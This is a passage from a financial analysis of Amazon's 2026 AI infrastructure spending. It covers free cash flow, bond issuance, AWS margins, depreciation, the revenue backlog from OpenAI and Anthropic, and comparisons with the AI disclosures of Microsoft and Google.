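| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | -$42.4 billion |

Amazon's spending on property and equipment over the latest twelve months was $94.8 billion higher than the year before. AP's *The sell-off for tech stocks worsens* (2026) mistakenly gives that increase as the total.

Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 鲍, up from $53.1 billion in the second. Some of the increase may have been payment for property and equipment it had already received. In the year to June, Amazon had received $29.3 billion more property and equipment than it had paid for.

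After three quarters, Amazon had spent about $172 billion of the $220 billion. If it keeps to the plan, it will spend only about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, far less than in the third. Free cash flow for 2026 would then be around minus $45 billion, assuming cash from operations keeps rising at its recent pace. Some analysts had forecast smaller outflows for 2026 after Amazon announced the $200 billion plan in February, with Morgan Stanley expecting about $17 billion and Bank of America $28 billion.

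A recovery in 2027 looks unlikely. According to Millward, Jassy said on the October call that Amazon would spend "meaningfully more in 2027". If cash from operations grew by 29% again, as it did in the latest twelve months, it would reach about $225 billion, barely enough to cover another year of spending at the 2026 level.

### Borrowing the difference

Amazon has borrowed heavily to help pay for this spending. Its long-term debt almost doubled in the first half of 2026, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. Free cash flow explains only part of the increase, because it leaves out the $39.8 billion Amazon spent on acquisitions and stakes in other companies over the same six months.

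The company has also sought lenders in new places. In June it raised C$14 billion, or about $10 billion, in the largest Canadian dollar bond sale ever (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). In July it set out to raise at least $25 billion more (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*). In September its first sterling bond raised £4.25 billion, or $5.76 billion (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*).

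In December Amazon turned to convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares if the share price rises far enough. The bonds pay 0.75% interest and are due in January 2030, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Lenders accept such a low rate because they might profit from the shares. Amazon is also spending $1.39 billion on contracts to limit how much a conversion would dilute existing shareholders. Including those contracts, the borrowing costs roughly 4% a year. Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026) lists capital expenditure among the possible uses of the money.

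Amazon can afford this debt. At the end of June it owed less in long-term debt than it took in from operations over a year, and it held $123 billion in cash and marketable securities. Quarterly interest expense had risen from $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion, but operating income for the quarter was $27.5 billion. According to 鲍, Jassy told investors in October that Amazon could fund the plan. These figures support that claim, but they don't show whether the investment will earn a good return.

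### What AWS earns now

AWS has become more profitable while Amazon has been spending more on it.

| Quarter | AWS operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $11.5 billion | 39.5% |
| Q2 2025 | $10.2 billion | 32.9% |
| Q3 2025 | $11.4 billion | 34.6% |
| Q4 2025 | $12.5 billion | 35.0% |
| Q1 2026 | $14.2 billion | 37.7% |
| Q2 2026 | $16.6 billion | 39.4% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.8 billion | 38.7% |

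AWS's quarterly operating income rose by $6.4 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, or about $26 billion a year. That is 22% of the $115.9 billion Amazon spent in the year before, compared with 15% before tax in the example. This is the best evidence so far that the spending is paying off, although not all of the extra profit came from that year's spending.

Amazon also reported a record company-wide operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter of 2026, while its free cash flow was deeply negative. Net income is a poor guide to whether the spending is paying off. It reached $62.6 billion in the second quarter, but that reflected $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income, mostly from Amazon's investments in Anthropic.

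AWS's overall margin of 39.4% in the second quarter of 2026 doesn't show how profitable AI is. AI made up about 15% of AWS's revenue that quarter. If AI's margin was 10%, the rest of AWS must have had a margin of 44.6%. If AI's margin was 35%, the margin for the rest was 40.2%. Both are possible, and Amazon doesn't publish separate margins for AI and the rest of AWS.

Jassy has described the AI margin only relative to the past. In July he called it "a little bit ahead" of the path core services had followed. By October, according to Millward, it was "well ahead of where they were on core at a similar time of evolution" and "rapidly improving" despite memory costs and depreciation.

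Investors can't check this comparison either. If Jassy meant a similar age, AI in 2026 corresponds to AWS in about 2009, and Amazon didn't publish AWS's profits for that year. The margin may have been very low or negative, in which case AI could be well ahead of it and still earn much less than the core does today. If he meant a similar size, the claim is more impressive, because the comparison is with 2018, when AWS had an operating margin of 28% on revenue of $25.7 billion.

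### Depreciation still to come

AWS's profit doesn't yet include most of the cost of what Amazon is building. In the twelve months to June 2026, Amazon spent $169.0 billion on property and equipment but recorded $75.2 billion of depreciation and amortisation, a figure that also includes some costs for video content and leases. Spending grew by 64% over the year and depreciation by 28%.

More depreciation will follow as data centres open. At the example's rate of $12.24 for every $100 spent, AWS's assumed $165 billion of spending in 2026 would add about $20 billion a year in depreciation, more than a quarter of AWS's current operating income. AWS would need enough new revenue to cover that amount to keep its profit from falling.

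The size of the depreciation charge will depend on how long the equipment lasts. In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued that large technology companies were spreading the cost of AI equipment over too many years, given that Nvidia releases new products every two to three years. He estimated that they would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

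Burry's accusation applies less to Amazon than to some of its competitors. Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from five years to six in 2024, but in 2025 it went back to five for some servers and networking equipment because technology was changing faster, particularly in AI. It expected the 2025 change to reduce that year's operating income by about $700 million. So Amazon has already accepted part of Burry's argument, though five years is still much longer than the two or three he had in mind.

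AWS can also keep using older chips when new ones arrive by moving them from training to less demanding inference. Rental prices for the previous Trainium generation have risen, which suggests that older chips remain useful for years, at least during a shortage.

The shortage of power could shorten the chips' useful lives, though. Suppose a data centre is limited to 100 megawatts and new chips do three times as much work per watt. AWS could triple the data centre's output by replacing chips that still work, and would do so if the extra revenue exceeded the cost of the new chips. It would then have to move the old chips to a site with spare power or retire them early.

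Jassy answers worries that the equipment will have a short life by saying it breaks even in less than three years. If he is right, AWS wouldn't lose money on equipment that lasted only three years, but its return would still drop from 12% to 5% in the example.

### The case that Amazon is building too much

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimated how much revenue the AI industry needed. He started with Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales and doubled them to include the rest of the cost of running a data centre. Then he doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. He arrived at $600 billion a year, far more than AI was bringing in.

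Jim Covello, head of equity research at Goldman Sachs, asked in the same month what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He doubted the technology could do work complex enough to justify its price.

Covello's argument is much weaker now that companies pay a great deal for AI to write software and do other skilled work. Cahn's is harder to dismiss because spending has grown along with revenue. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) puts the expected 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion. At $39 of new yearly revenue for every $100 spent, they would need about $270 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest developers that rent such capacity, had a combined run rate of about $131 billion in the autumn. This comparison is only a rough guide to how much growth the industry is counting on,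 because many other customers also pay for AI and not all of the spending is for it.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, said in October 2025 that AI was in an "industrial bubble". He still expected enormous benefits to society, as with the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which produced life-saving drugs even though many investors lost their money. That would be little comfort to Amazon's shareholders. His view is also hard to reconcile with Jassy's, who answered "no" six months later to the question of whether AI was in a bubble.

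Jassy replies that customers have already committed to much of the new capacity, so Amazon isn't building ahead of demand. On the October call he said Amazon had planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters. A five-year contract would outlast the equipment's break-even period by about two years, as long as the customer can keep paying.

Amazon also has some room to adjust its spending. If demand weakened, it could finish a building and delay buying the chips, which are the larger part of the cost in the example. It couldn't easily recover what it had already spent on land, power and construction.

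Amazon could further reduce the risk of empty data centres by renting capacity from other companies, including neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips. But Jassy said this would lower a cloud provider's operating margin by about 35 percentage points compared with leasing data centres for the long term. On $100 of revenue, a profit of $39 would fall to $4. Amazon therefore prefers to own most of its capacity or lease it for long periods, which keeps its profit higher but leaves it with the risk.

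### The first growth wave

Jassy's main evidence that free cash flow will recover is AWS's history. He wrote that Amazon had been through the same cycle during AWS's first period of rapid growth and had "liked the results". He recalled that a senior leader opened the discussion at a 2014 planning meeting by asking why Amazon was in this business at all.

The question was reasonable at the time. AWS's sales grew by 49% in 2014, but its operating income before stock-based pay fell from $673 million to $660 million, and its margin fell from 22% to 14%. The next year sales rose by 70% and operating income almost tripled, to $1.9 billion. AWS's 2014 profit was a poor guide to what became one of the best investments in Amazon's history.

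The current wave differs most in its size. Amazon spent about $4.9 billion on property and equipment in 2014, or 5.5% of its sales, excluding equipment acquired through leases. In the twelve months to September 2026, it spent about 26% of its sales. Free cash flow stayed positive in 2014, at $1.9 billion, so Amazon never had to borrow nearly as much during the earlier wave as it does now.

AWS also had fewer strong competitors then. Microsoft and Google were still building up their cloud businesses, but both now have large ones and are expanding them at the same time as AWS. If all three end up with spare capacity, they may cut prices, and AWS would earn less from its data centres even if it kept them full.

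Amazon has a more recent precedent for negative free cash flow. After it built too many warehouses during the pandemic, its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in 2021 and negative $11.6 billion in 2022. It recovered to $36.8 billion in 2023, partly because Amazon spent less. This shows that Amazon can recover from overbuilding, but also that its management can misjudge demand.

### The share price after the October results

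Amazon's shares initially fell in after-hours trading on October 29, after the company reported its third-quarter results. Herrera puts the drop at 5%, while D'Innocenzio puts it at 7% and links it to the cash Amazon was burning. *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락* (정, 2026) reports that the shares had already lost 4.3% in regular trading that day, closing at $243.79. Alphabet's shares had dropped more than 12% the same day after it, too, reported burning through more cash.

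Amazon disappointed on more than spending. Its sales and earnings per share were slightly below forecasts, its advertising business grew by 12%, less than analysts had expected, and its guidance for fourth-quarter operating income was low. Part of the weakness came from moving its Prime Day sale to the second quarter in most large countries, which took about four percentage points off third-quarter sales growth.

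Amazon recovered most of its after-hours fall the next day, October 30. It was down 4.4% shortly after the market opened but closed only 1.41% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). That was a smaller drop than the Nasdaq's 2.86% or the S&P 500's 1.82%. KSL's *Wall Street drops to its worst day since June* attributes the wider sell-off to worries that enthusiasm for AI had pushed share prices too high.

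By December 1 the shares had more than recovered, closing at about $262, some 9% higher than on October 30. I calculated that close from the conversion price of Amazon's new bonds, which the company set at $341.23, 30% above the day's closing price.

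## How firm is the demand behind the spending?

Jassy said customers had already made commitments for "a substantial portion" of AWS's 2026 capital spending, but he gave no percentage. He named only OpenAI's commitment. According to Amazon, other agreements were complete but unannounced, or still "deep in process". Jassy didn't say whether he had counted any of the unfinished agreements, which aren't binding.

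It is also hard to say what it means for commitments to cover capital spending, because Amazon spends the money up front and receives the committed revenue over many years. The earlier example, in which every $100 of spending has to bring in $39 a year, allows a rough comparison. If three-quarters of the $200 billion plan goes to AWS, AWS needs about $58 billion of yearly revenue from that spending. OpenAI's $100 billion over eight years averages $12.5 billion a year, or 21% of that revenue. Later in April, Anthropic promised an average of at least $11 billion a year, or another 19%.

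The two agreements could therefore cover about 40% of AWS's 2026 spending. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic already rents older machines from AWS and both agreements also depend on capacity that AWS will pay for after 2026.

### What a customer promises

Cloud customers can pay for what they use and stop at any time, but large customers often commit to spending a minimum over several years in return for a lower price. A company that commits to $10 million a year and uses only $7 million of services still owes the other $3 million, a payment known as a true-up.

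Anthropic's agreement with Amazon includes a true-up, so Anthropic owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) puts this minimum at $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. US companies file a Form S-1 before selling shares to the public, and Anthropic's is dated October 26. Anthropic can cancel the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

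Companies report the total of such promises in their financial filings. Amazon's total, usually called its backlog, is the value of services that customers have contracted for and Amazon has not yet delivered. Most of it belongs to AWS. It excludes contracts with an original term of a year or less and anything customers buy beyond the minimum they committed to. US accounting rules also let a company count a contract only if it thinks it will probably collect the money.

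Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter reports a backlog of about $364 billion at the end of March, with an average remaining life of 5.5 years. Spread evenly over that time, the backlog would bring in about $66 billion a year, or 44% of AWS's first-quarter run rate. The early years will probably bring in less, because AWS hasn't yet built some of the capacity. Amazon also cautions that the timing depends on how much customers use and on its own performance, and that some revenue may arrive after a contract was due to end.

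### If a customer cannot pay

If a customer with a ten-year, $110 billion contract failed after three years, having paid $33 billion, the other $77 billion would drop out of the backlog and AWS would never record it as revenue. Under US bankruptcy law, a failed company can usually abandon a contract like this. Amazon would have to claim damages alongside the company's other unsecured creditors and might recover little.

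Amazon sets money aside for customers who don't pay, but only for amounts it has already billed or earned. At the end of March this reserve was $2.6 billion, and customers owed Amazon $43.3 billion.

If a large AI developer failed, AWS would keep the data centres and chips it had been renting to that developer, and during a shortage it could quickly rent them to someone else. But such a failure is most likely when demand for AI is weak, which is also when AWS would find it hardest to replace a large customer.

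Amazon's own commitments also run longer than its customers' contracts. At the end of March, it had signed $106.3 billion of leases that had not yet started, with $69.8 billion of the payments due after 2030. Some of the leases are for warehouses and other buildings, but to fill its data centres into the late 2030s, AWS will need many customers to renew.

### From $244 billion to $578 billion

Amazon's backlog more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. It rose from $244 billion at the end of 2025 to $496 billion at the end of June, according to *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026). Amazon put the September figure at $578 billion on its October call, according to 鲍.

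The table subtracts the announced OpenAI and Anthropic contracts at their full value to estimate how much came from everyone else.

| End of | Backlog | OpenAI and Anthropic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $244 billion | $38 billion | $206 billion |
| March 2026 | $364 billion | $138 billion | $226 billion |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | $248 billion | $248 billion |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | $248 billion | $330 billion |

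By this estimate, the two developers accounted for $210 billion of the $252 billion increase in the first half of the year, and for half the backlog by June. Their share then fell to 43%. Sean used the same method for Anthropic alone and got about 19% of the September total.

The table overstates what OpenAI and Anthropic still owe because they have already used some of what they promised to buy. But it may also omit some commitments. Anthropic may have had earlier ones that Amazon never announced, and Amazon lists OpenAI again among the customers that signed AWS agreements in the third quarter, without giving an amount.

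That list has more than 20 names, including Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Verizon and NATO. So most of the $82 billion increase in the third quarter may have come from other customers, but one very large contract could also account for much of it.

By July Amazon was making a stronger claim than "a substantial portion". Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of that month's earnings call, summarises management as saying that customers had already booked most of the capacity for 2027 and 2028. Management also said that new contracts would reflect the higher cost of components. Contracts signed before memory prices rose could be just as firm but earn AWS less than it expected, unless they let it raise its prices.

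### The $225 billion for Trainium

Amazon has also announced $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium. Adding these to the March backlog, for a total of $589 billion, would count many contracts twice, because a signed Trainium contract that runs for more than a year should already be in the backlog.

The overlap with the March figure is only partial, though, because Anthropic signed its new agreement in April. Amazon may also count reservations that don't yet meet the accounting definition of backlog.

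Most of the $225 billion could come from two customers. OpenAI's $100 billion expansion and Anthropic's $110 billion minimum total $210 billion, and both rely heavily on Trainium. Anthropic's contract also covers Graviton, so the Trainium part is somewhat smaller. According to 鲍, Amazon said in October that commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than twentyfold in a year.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

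OpenAI's first AWS contract, from November 2025, was for $38 billion over seven years and mainly covered machines with Nvidia chips. The expansion in early 2026 added $100 billion over eight years. Amazon (2026) expects OpenAI to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity under the expansion, with use rising from 2027.

Anthropic secured up to five gigawatts of new capacity under its ten-year agreement. The agreement covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations. Amazon says it also includes tens of millions of Graviton cores and more inference capacity in Asia and Europe.

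| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to AWS | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years | At least $110 billion over ten years |
| Capacity | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium, plus Nvidia machines | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Invested by Amazon | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| Amazon may still invest | $35 billion | Up to about $15 billion |

Anthropic's minimum probably doesn't pay for all five gigawatts. OpenAI's expansion works out at $6.25 billion a year for each gigawatt. At that price, Anthropic's average minimum of $11 billion a year would pay for less than two gigawatts. The comparison is rough because both customers will start small and build up, but it suggests that much of the capacity in the Anthropic announcement is an option rather than a firm order.

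Amazon's filing says that both contracts also include obligations about the performance of its chips, but it doesn't say what happens if the chips fall short. If Trainium4 turned out slower than promised, AWS might have to supply more chips for the same money or let a customer spend less.

### When Amazon funds its own customers

Amazon is a major investor in both companies. It put $15 billion into OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 and must buy another $35 billion of shares once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists in the US. The obligation ends if neither has happened by the end of 2028. OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh, so Amazon may have to pay the $35 billion in a year when it already plans to spend more on data centres.

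Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and another $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports. It also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. None of that money was available at first, but Anthropic can draw on it as Amazon delivers computing capacity, in exchange for shares or notes that convert into shares. Amazon could instead put $5 billion into Anthropic's other funding rounds, which would reduce the limit. If half of the $10 billion was invested under that option, up to $15 billion remains.

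Amazon may be paying for its own sales. For example, it could invest $10 in an AI developer that spends all of it on AWS, while AWS pays $3 for electricity and other running costs.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| AWS revenue | +$10 |
| Free cash flow | +$7 |
| Amazon's total cash | -$3 |
| Shares in the developer | +$10 |

When Amazon invests in a company that spends the money on AWS, AWS's revenue and Amazon's free cash flow both rise, even though Amazon has less cash than before. Free cash flow rises because it includes the customer's payments but not Amazon's investment. Whether Amazon has gained depends on what its shares in that company turn out to be worth.

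Suppose the developer also earns $40 from its own customers and spends $30 on AWS. Amazon's $10 could have paid for at most a third of that, so at least $20 came from other sources.

The actual agreements look more like this second case. If Amazon invests everything it has agreed to, its investment in OpenAI will total $50 billion, equal to 36% of what OpenAI has promised AWS. Its investments in Anthropic from April 2026 onward could reach $25 billion, equal to 23% of Anthropic's minimum commitment. Even if both companies spent all of this money on AWS, most of what they owe would have to come from customers and other investors.

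The effect could be larger in the early years, because Amazon invests sooner than the developers spend. The $15 billion it invested in OpenAI in early 2026 is more than OpenAI's average yearly payment under the $100 billion expansion.

Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to their own customers in the late 1990s, and lost billions when many of those customers failed. Amazon bought shares instead, so it benefits if the developers do well. But if one of them fails, Amazon loses a large customer and most of its investment at the same time.

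### Gains on Anthropic are not AWS revenue

Amazon's stake in Anthropic has also produced very large paper profits. In the second quarter, Amazon had $53.4 billion of other income, more than AWS's revenue of $42.2 billion. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla's *Amazon postQ* (2026) attributes most of that other income to AI investments.

Amazon values its Anthropic preferred stock at the last known price. When Anthropic sells similar shares to new investors for more, Amazon raises the value of its own stock and records the increase as income. This income doesn't come from selling cloud services, so AWS's revenue and operating income don't change. Amazon also receives no cash.

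AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's second-quarter filing as putting this increase at about $50.5 billion. The amount is plausible. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in its next funding round, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon valued its preferred stock at $32.0 billion at the end of March, and an increase in the same proportion would add about $49 billion. (The actual calculation is more complicated, because the round created new shares and Amazon bought more stock during the quarter.)

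These gains can make Amazon's net income grow faster or slower than its operating income. In the third quarter, net income fell to $20.7 billion from $21.2 billion a year earlier, although operating income rose to $28.1 billion from $17.4 billion. Amazon explained that the year-earlier quarter had included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic.

### How much AI revenue comes from two customers?

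Amazon does not disclose how much OpenAI and Anthropic pay AWS, but their contracts allow a rough estimate for the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing that quarter. Tully calculates that Anthropic's contractual minimums average $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon. If Anthropic divided its actual spending the same way, AWS received 40% of it, or about $2.2 billion. That would be 36% of AWS's AI revenue of roughly $6.25 billion.

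OpenAI's original contract averages about $1.4 billion a quarter, which would be another 22% of AWS's AI revenue. OpenAI probably paid less than that, because AWS was still installing the machines. Anthropic and OpenAI together may therefore have supplied between 36% and 58% of that revenue. The range could easily be wrong, since Anthropic has other suppliers and may not have split its spending in proportion to its contracts.

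AWS as a whole depends on them much less, since the same payments make up 5% to 9% of its total revenue for the quarter.

AWS also depends on Anthropic as a supplier, because most Bedrock customers use Claude. Amazon has reduced that dependence during 2026 by adding OpenAI's latest models to Bedrock.

### Customers who have promised less

Bedrock is Amazon's best evidence that demand for AI extends beyond a few developers. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on it, according to Anthropic. Fortune 500 companies increased their spending on Bedrock almost sevenfold in the year to the third quarter. Millward reports that Jassy now thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2.

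Customers can use Bedrock without a long contract and pay for each token, so much of this spending never appears in the backlog. The spending is strong evidence of current demand because customers are paying for what they use now, but they can stop quickly. Commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic last much longer, but they partly reflect forecasts of what those companies will sell in the 2030s.

Having many small customers also protects AWS from the failure of any one of them. If 100,000 customers each spent $50,000 a year, they would bring in $5 billion, and losing a hundred of them would reduce that by 0.1%. A general fall in AI spending would do more damage because it would affect the small customers and the large developers together.

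### Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay?

Anthropic can pay what it owes in the near term. Sean reports that $69.8 billion of its commitments to all suppliers fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company had about twice that amount available, with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit. It also expected to raise around $100 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Tully.

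Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash from its operations than it paid out in the first half of the year, so it didn't need Amazon's investment to cover its AWS bills in that period.

The later years are less certain. Anthropic has signed up for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure in total, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments due in the next twelve months alone slightly exceed that annualized revenue. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second.

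Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing bills are fixed. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company had bought computing cautiously, warning that it could go under if its forecasts of revenue growth were even slightly wrong. Anthropic has since bought far more computing, after its revenue grew much faster than it had expected.

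OpenAI is harder to judge because it has not published comparable accounts. Its two AWS contracts average about $18 billion a year, or 36% of its annualised revenue, which stopped growing in the autumn. It also has to pay other large suppliers, including Microsoft, from which it agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services. It can still pay with investors' money, but AWS's largest customer commitment then depends on OpenAI's ability to keep raising it.

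## How does the figure compare with what Microsoft and Google disclose?

Microsoft reported an AI run rate of more than $37 billion for the same quarter in which AWS's was $15 billion. Microsoft's figure covers the whole company, including a large office-software business that AWS doesn't have, so it doesn't show that Microsoft's AI cloud business was two and a half times the size of AWS's. Google does not appear to have published a total for its AI revenue.

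### Microsoft's $37 billion

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the April 29 earnings call for January to March, "Our AI business surpassed $37 billion ARR, up 123%" (Microsoft, 2026). ARR often stands for annual recurring revenue, but Microsoft's written release calls the figure an "annual revenue run rate", the same kind of measure that Amazon uses.

Microsoft's AI run rate grew 123% in a year, which means it was about $16.6 billion in early 2025. AWS's AI business was about that size in early 2026.

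Microsoft seems to have defined its "AI business" no more precisely than Amazon defined its AI revenue. The business probably includes subscriptions to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, since finance chief Amy Hood discussed application pricing as well as hardware when an analyst asked about AI profit margins on the April call.

The figure probably also includes what OpenAI pays Microsoft, because Copilot alone is far too small to account for $37 billion. Copilot had just over 20 million paid seats, which would bring in about $7.2 billion a year at the list price of $30 a month, and large customers usually get a discount. Microsoft reported $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in its annual report for the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). That includes OpenAI's payments under a revenue-sharing agreement,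 which aren't cloud sales.

Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, attributes the 70% figure to Microsoft's filings. A rough calculation gives the same result. If Microsoft's AI revenue grew at a steady 123% a year, it came to about $34 billion in the year to June, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is about 70% of that. This assumes that Microsoft counts everything it receives from OpenAI as AI revenue.

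If OpenAI accounted for 70% of the $37 billion, Microsoft's other customers accounted for about $11 billion. Without Copilot, that falls to about $4 billion if Copilot customers paid the list price, or $7.5 billion if they paid half. AWS's AI revenue also depends on a few large developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 36% to 58% of its $15 billion run rate in April, the range estimated earlier for the second quarter, other customers accounted for $6 billion to $10 billion. These estimates are too rough to rank the two companies, but they suggest that most of Microsoft's lead came from OpenAI.

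Microsoft gave no new AI run rate on its July call or in its October release. If the run rate had kept growing at an annual rate of 123% after March 2026, it would have reached about $55 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

The payments from OpenAI better show how fast the business is growing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they came to $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That is an annual rate of $40 billion, more than Microsoft had reported for its entire AI business in April. According to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September. That is a little over two months of payments at the third-quarter rate.

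Microsoft recorded about $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the quarter, about as much as OpenAI recorded from all of its own customers. OpenAI needs investors' money to keep paying Microsoft that much, so this part of Microsoft's AI revenue is less secure than its size suggests.

### Google's growth without a total

Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes revenue and profit for Google Cloud as a whole. For AI, it mainly reports other measures, such as customer numbers. In July, nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, were using its Gemini Enterprise product, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. In October, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said 18 of its product lines each had more than $1 billion of annual revenue, but he gave no total for AI.

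Google Cloud's overall revenue rose 63% to $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Capital Brief. In the third quarter it rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which cites Alphabet's earnings report. That growth rate is consistent with the $15.2 billion that Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion* gives for the year-earlier quarter.

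Those two quarters allow a rough guess at Google's AI revenue. If Google Cloud had kept growing at 34%, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $20.3 billion. The other $10.4 billion, or about $42 billion a year, came from faster growth. If most of that was AI, Google's AI revenue had overtaken AWS's, which the earlier estimate put at about $33 billion. But Kurian credited core services as well as AI, and Google has published nothing that shows how much of the increase came from each.

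Part of Google Cloud's revenue growth also came from selling hardware. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and now sells complete TPU systems as well as renting them out. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth. Some of that revenue may not recur, because a sale is recorded sooner than a rental. AWS won't have comparable sales until late 2027.

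### The disclosures side by side

The table compares the three companies by calendar quarter. Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, so its first quarter of fiscal 2027 appears as the third quarter of 2026.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI measure, Q1 2026 | "AWS's AI revenue run rate" | "AI business" annual revenue run rate | None |
| Amount | Over $15 billion | Over $37 billion | |
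| Growth over a year | Not given | 123% | |
| What it covers | AWS's AI services | AI across the company, probably including Copilot and OpenAI | |
| Latest AI figure | Over $25 billion, Q2 2026 | No newer figure in July or in the October release | None |
| Cloud revenue, Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion, up 28% | Azure up 40%, amount not given | $20 billion, up 63% |
| Cloud revenue, Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion, up 39% | Azure $33.2 billion, up 48% | $30.7 billion, up 103% |
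| Backlog, March 2026 | $364 billion | $627 billion | Over $460 billion |
| Backlog, September 2026 | $578 billion | $677 billion | Roughly $520 billion to $560 billion |
| Capital spending planned for 2026, as of April | About $200 billion | About $190 billion | $180 billion to $190 billion |
| Capital spending, Q3 2026 | $75.9 billion | $45.2 billion | $51.4 billion |

The table's figure for Google's September backlog is converted from the headline of 王 (2026), *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*, which gives 3.7 trillion, apparently in yuan. The range covers exchange rates from 6.6 to 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

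### Which of these numbers can be compared?

The fairest comparison is between AWS's revenue and Azure's, though it only became possible in October. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, notes that Microsoft had never before reported Azure's quarterly revenue. It had reported quarterly growth rates for its "Azure and other cloud services" line, but a dollar figure only for the full year.

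Azure's revenue includes some AI software. On its July call, Microsoft (2026) credited part of Azure's growth to heavier use of GitHub Copilot, its tool for writing code. AWS's revenue includes a similar product, Kiro, so the two totals are still reasonably comparable.

"Microsoft Cloud" is a much broader total. It came to $63.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, but almost half of that came from outside Azure, including subscriptions to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. The total makes Microsoft Cloud look larger than AWS, but office subscriptions don't belong in that comparison. Google Cloud has the same problem on a smaller scale because it includes Workspace, Google's office software.

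Each company also has a service that offers customers a choice of AI models. Microsoft's is Foundry, which had 100,000 customers in July and had more than doubled its revenue in a year. Amazon claims hundreds of thousands of customers for its service, Bedrock, and their spending rose 170% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Bedrock appears to be growing much faster, although Microsoft's figure is for revenue and Amazon's is for customer spending.

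#### Backlog

Microsoft's backlog is the largest of the three, but it covers almost everything the company sells to businesses, including multi-year contracts for Microsoft 365. Its contracts also run out sooner, with an average of 2.3 years left in July, compared with 5.5 years for Amazon's in March. Microsoft expected to record about 30% of its $678 billion backlog, or roughly $200 billion, as revenue within twelve months. Amazon's March backlog would bring in about $66 billion a year if spread evenly.

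Amazon's and Google Cloud's backlogs grew quickly in early 2026. Google Cloud's nearly doubled in the first quarter, then grew much more slowly to $514 billion at the end of June. Microsoft's rose by about 8% in the second quarter, then shrank by about $1 billion between June and September, while Amazon's grew by $82 billion. Microsoft had warned that growth would be uneven because of the very large contracts it signed with OpenAI the year before.

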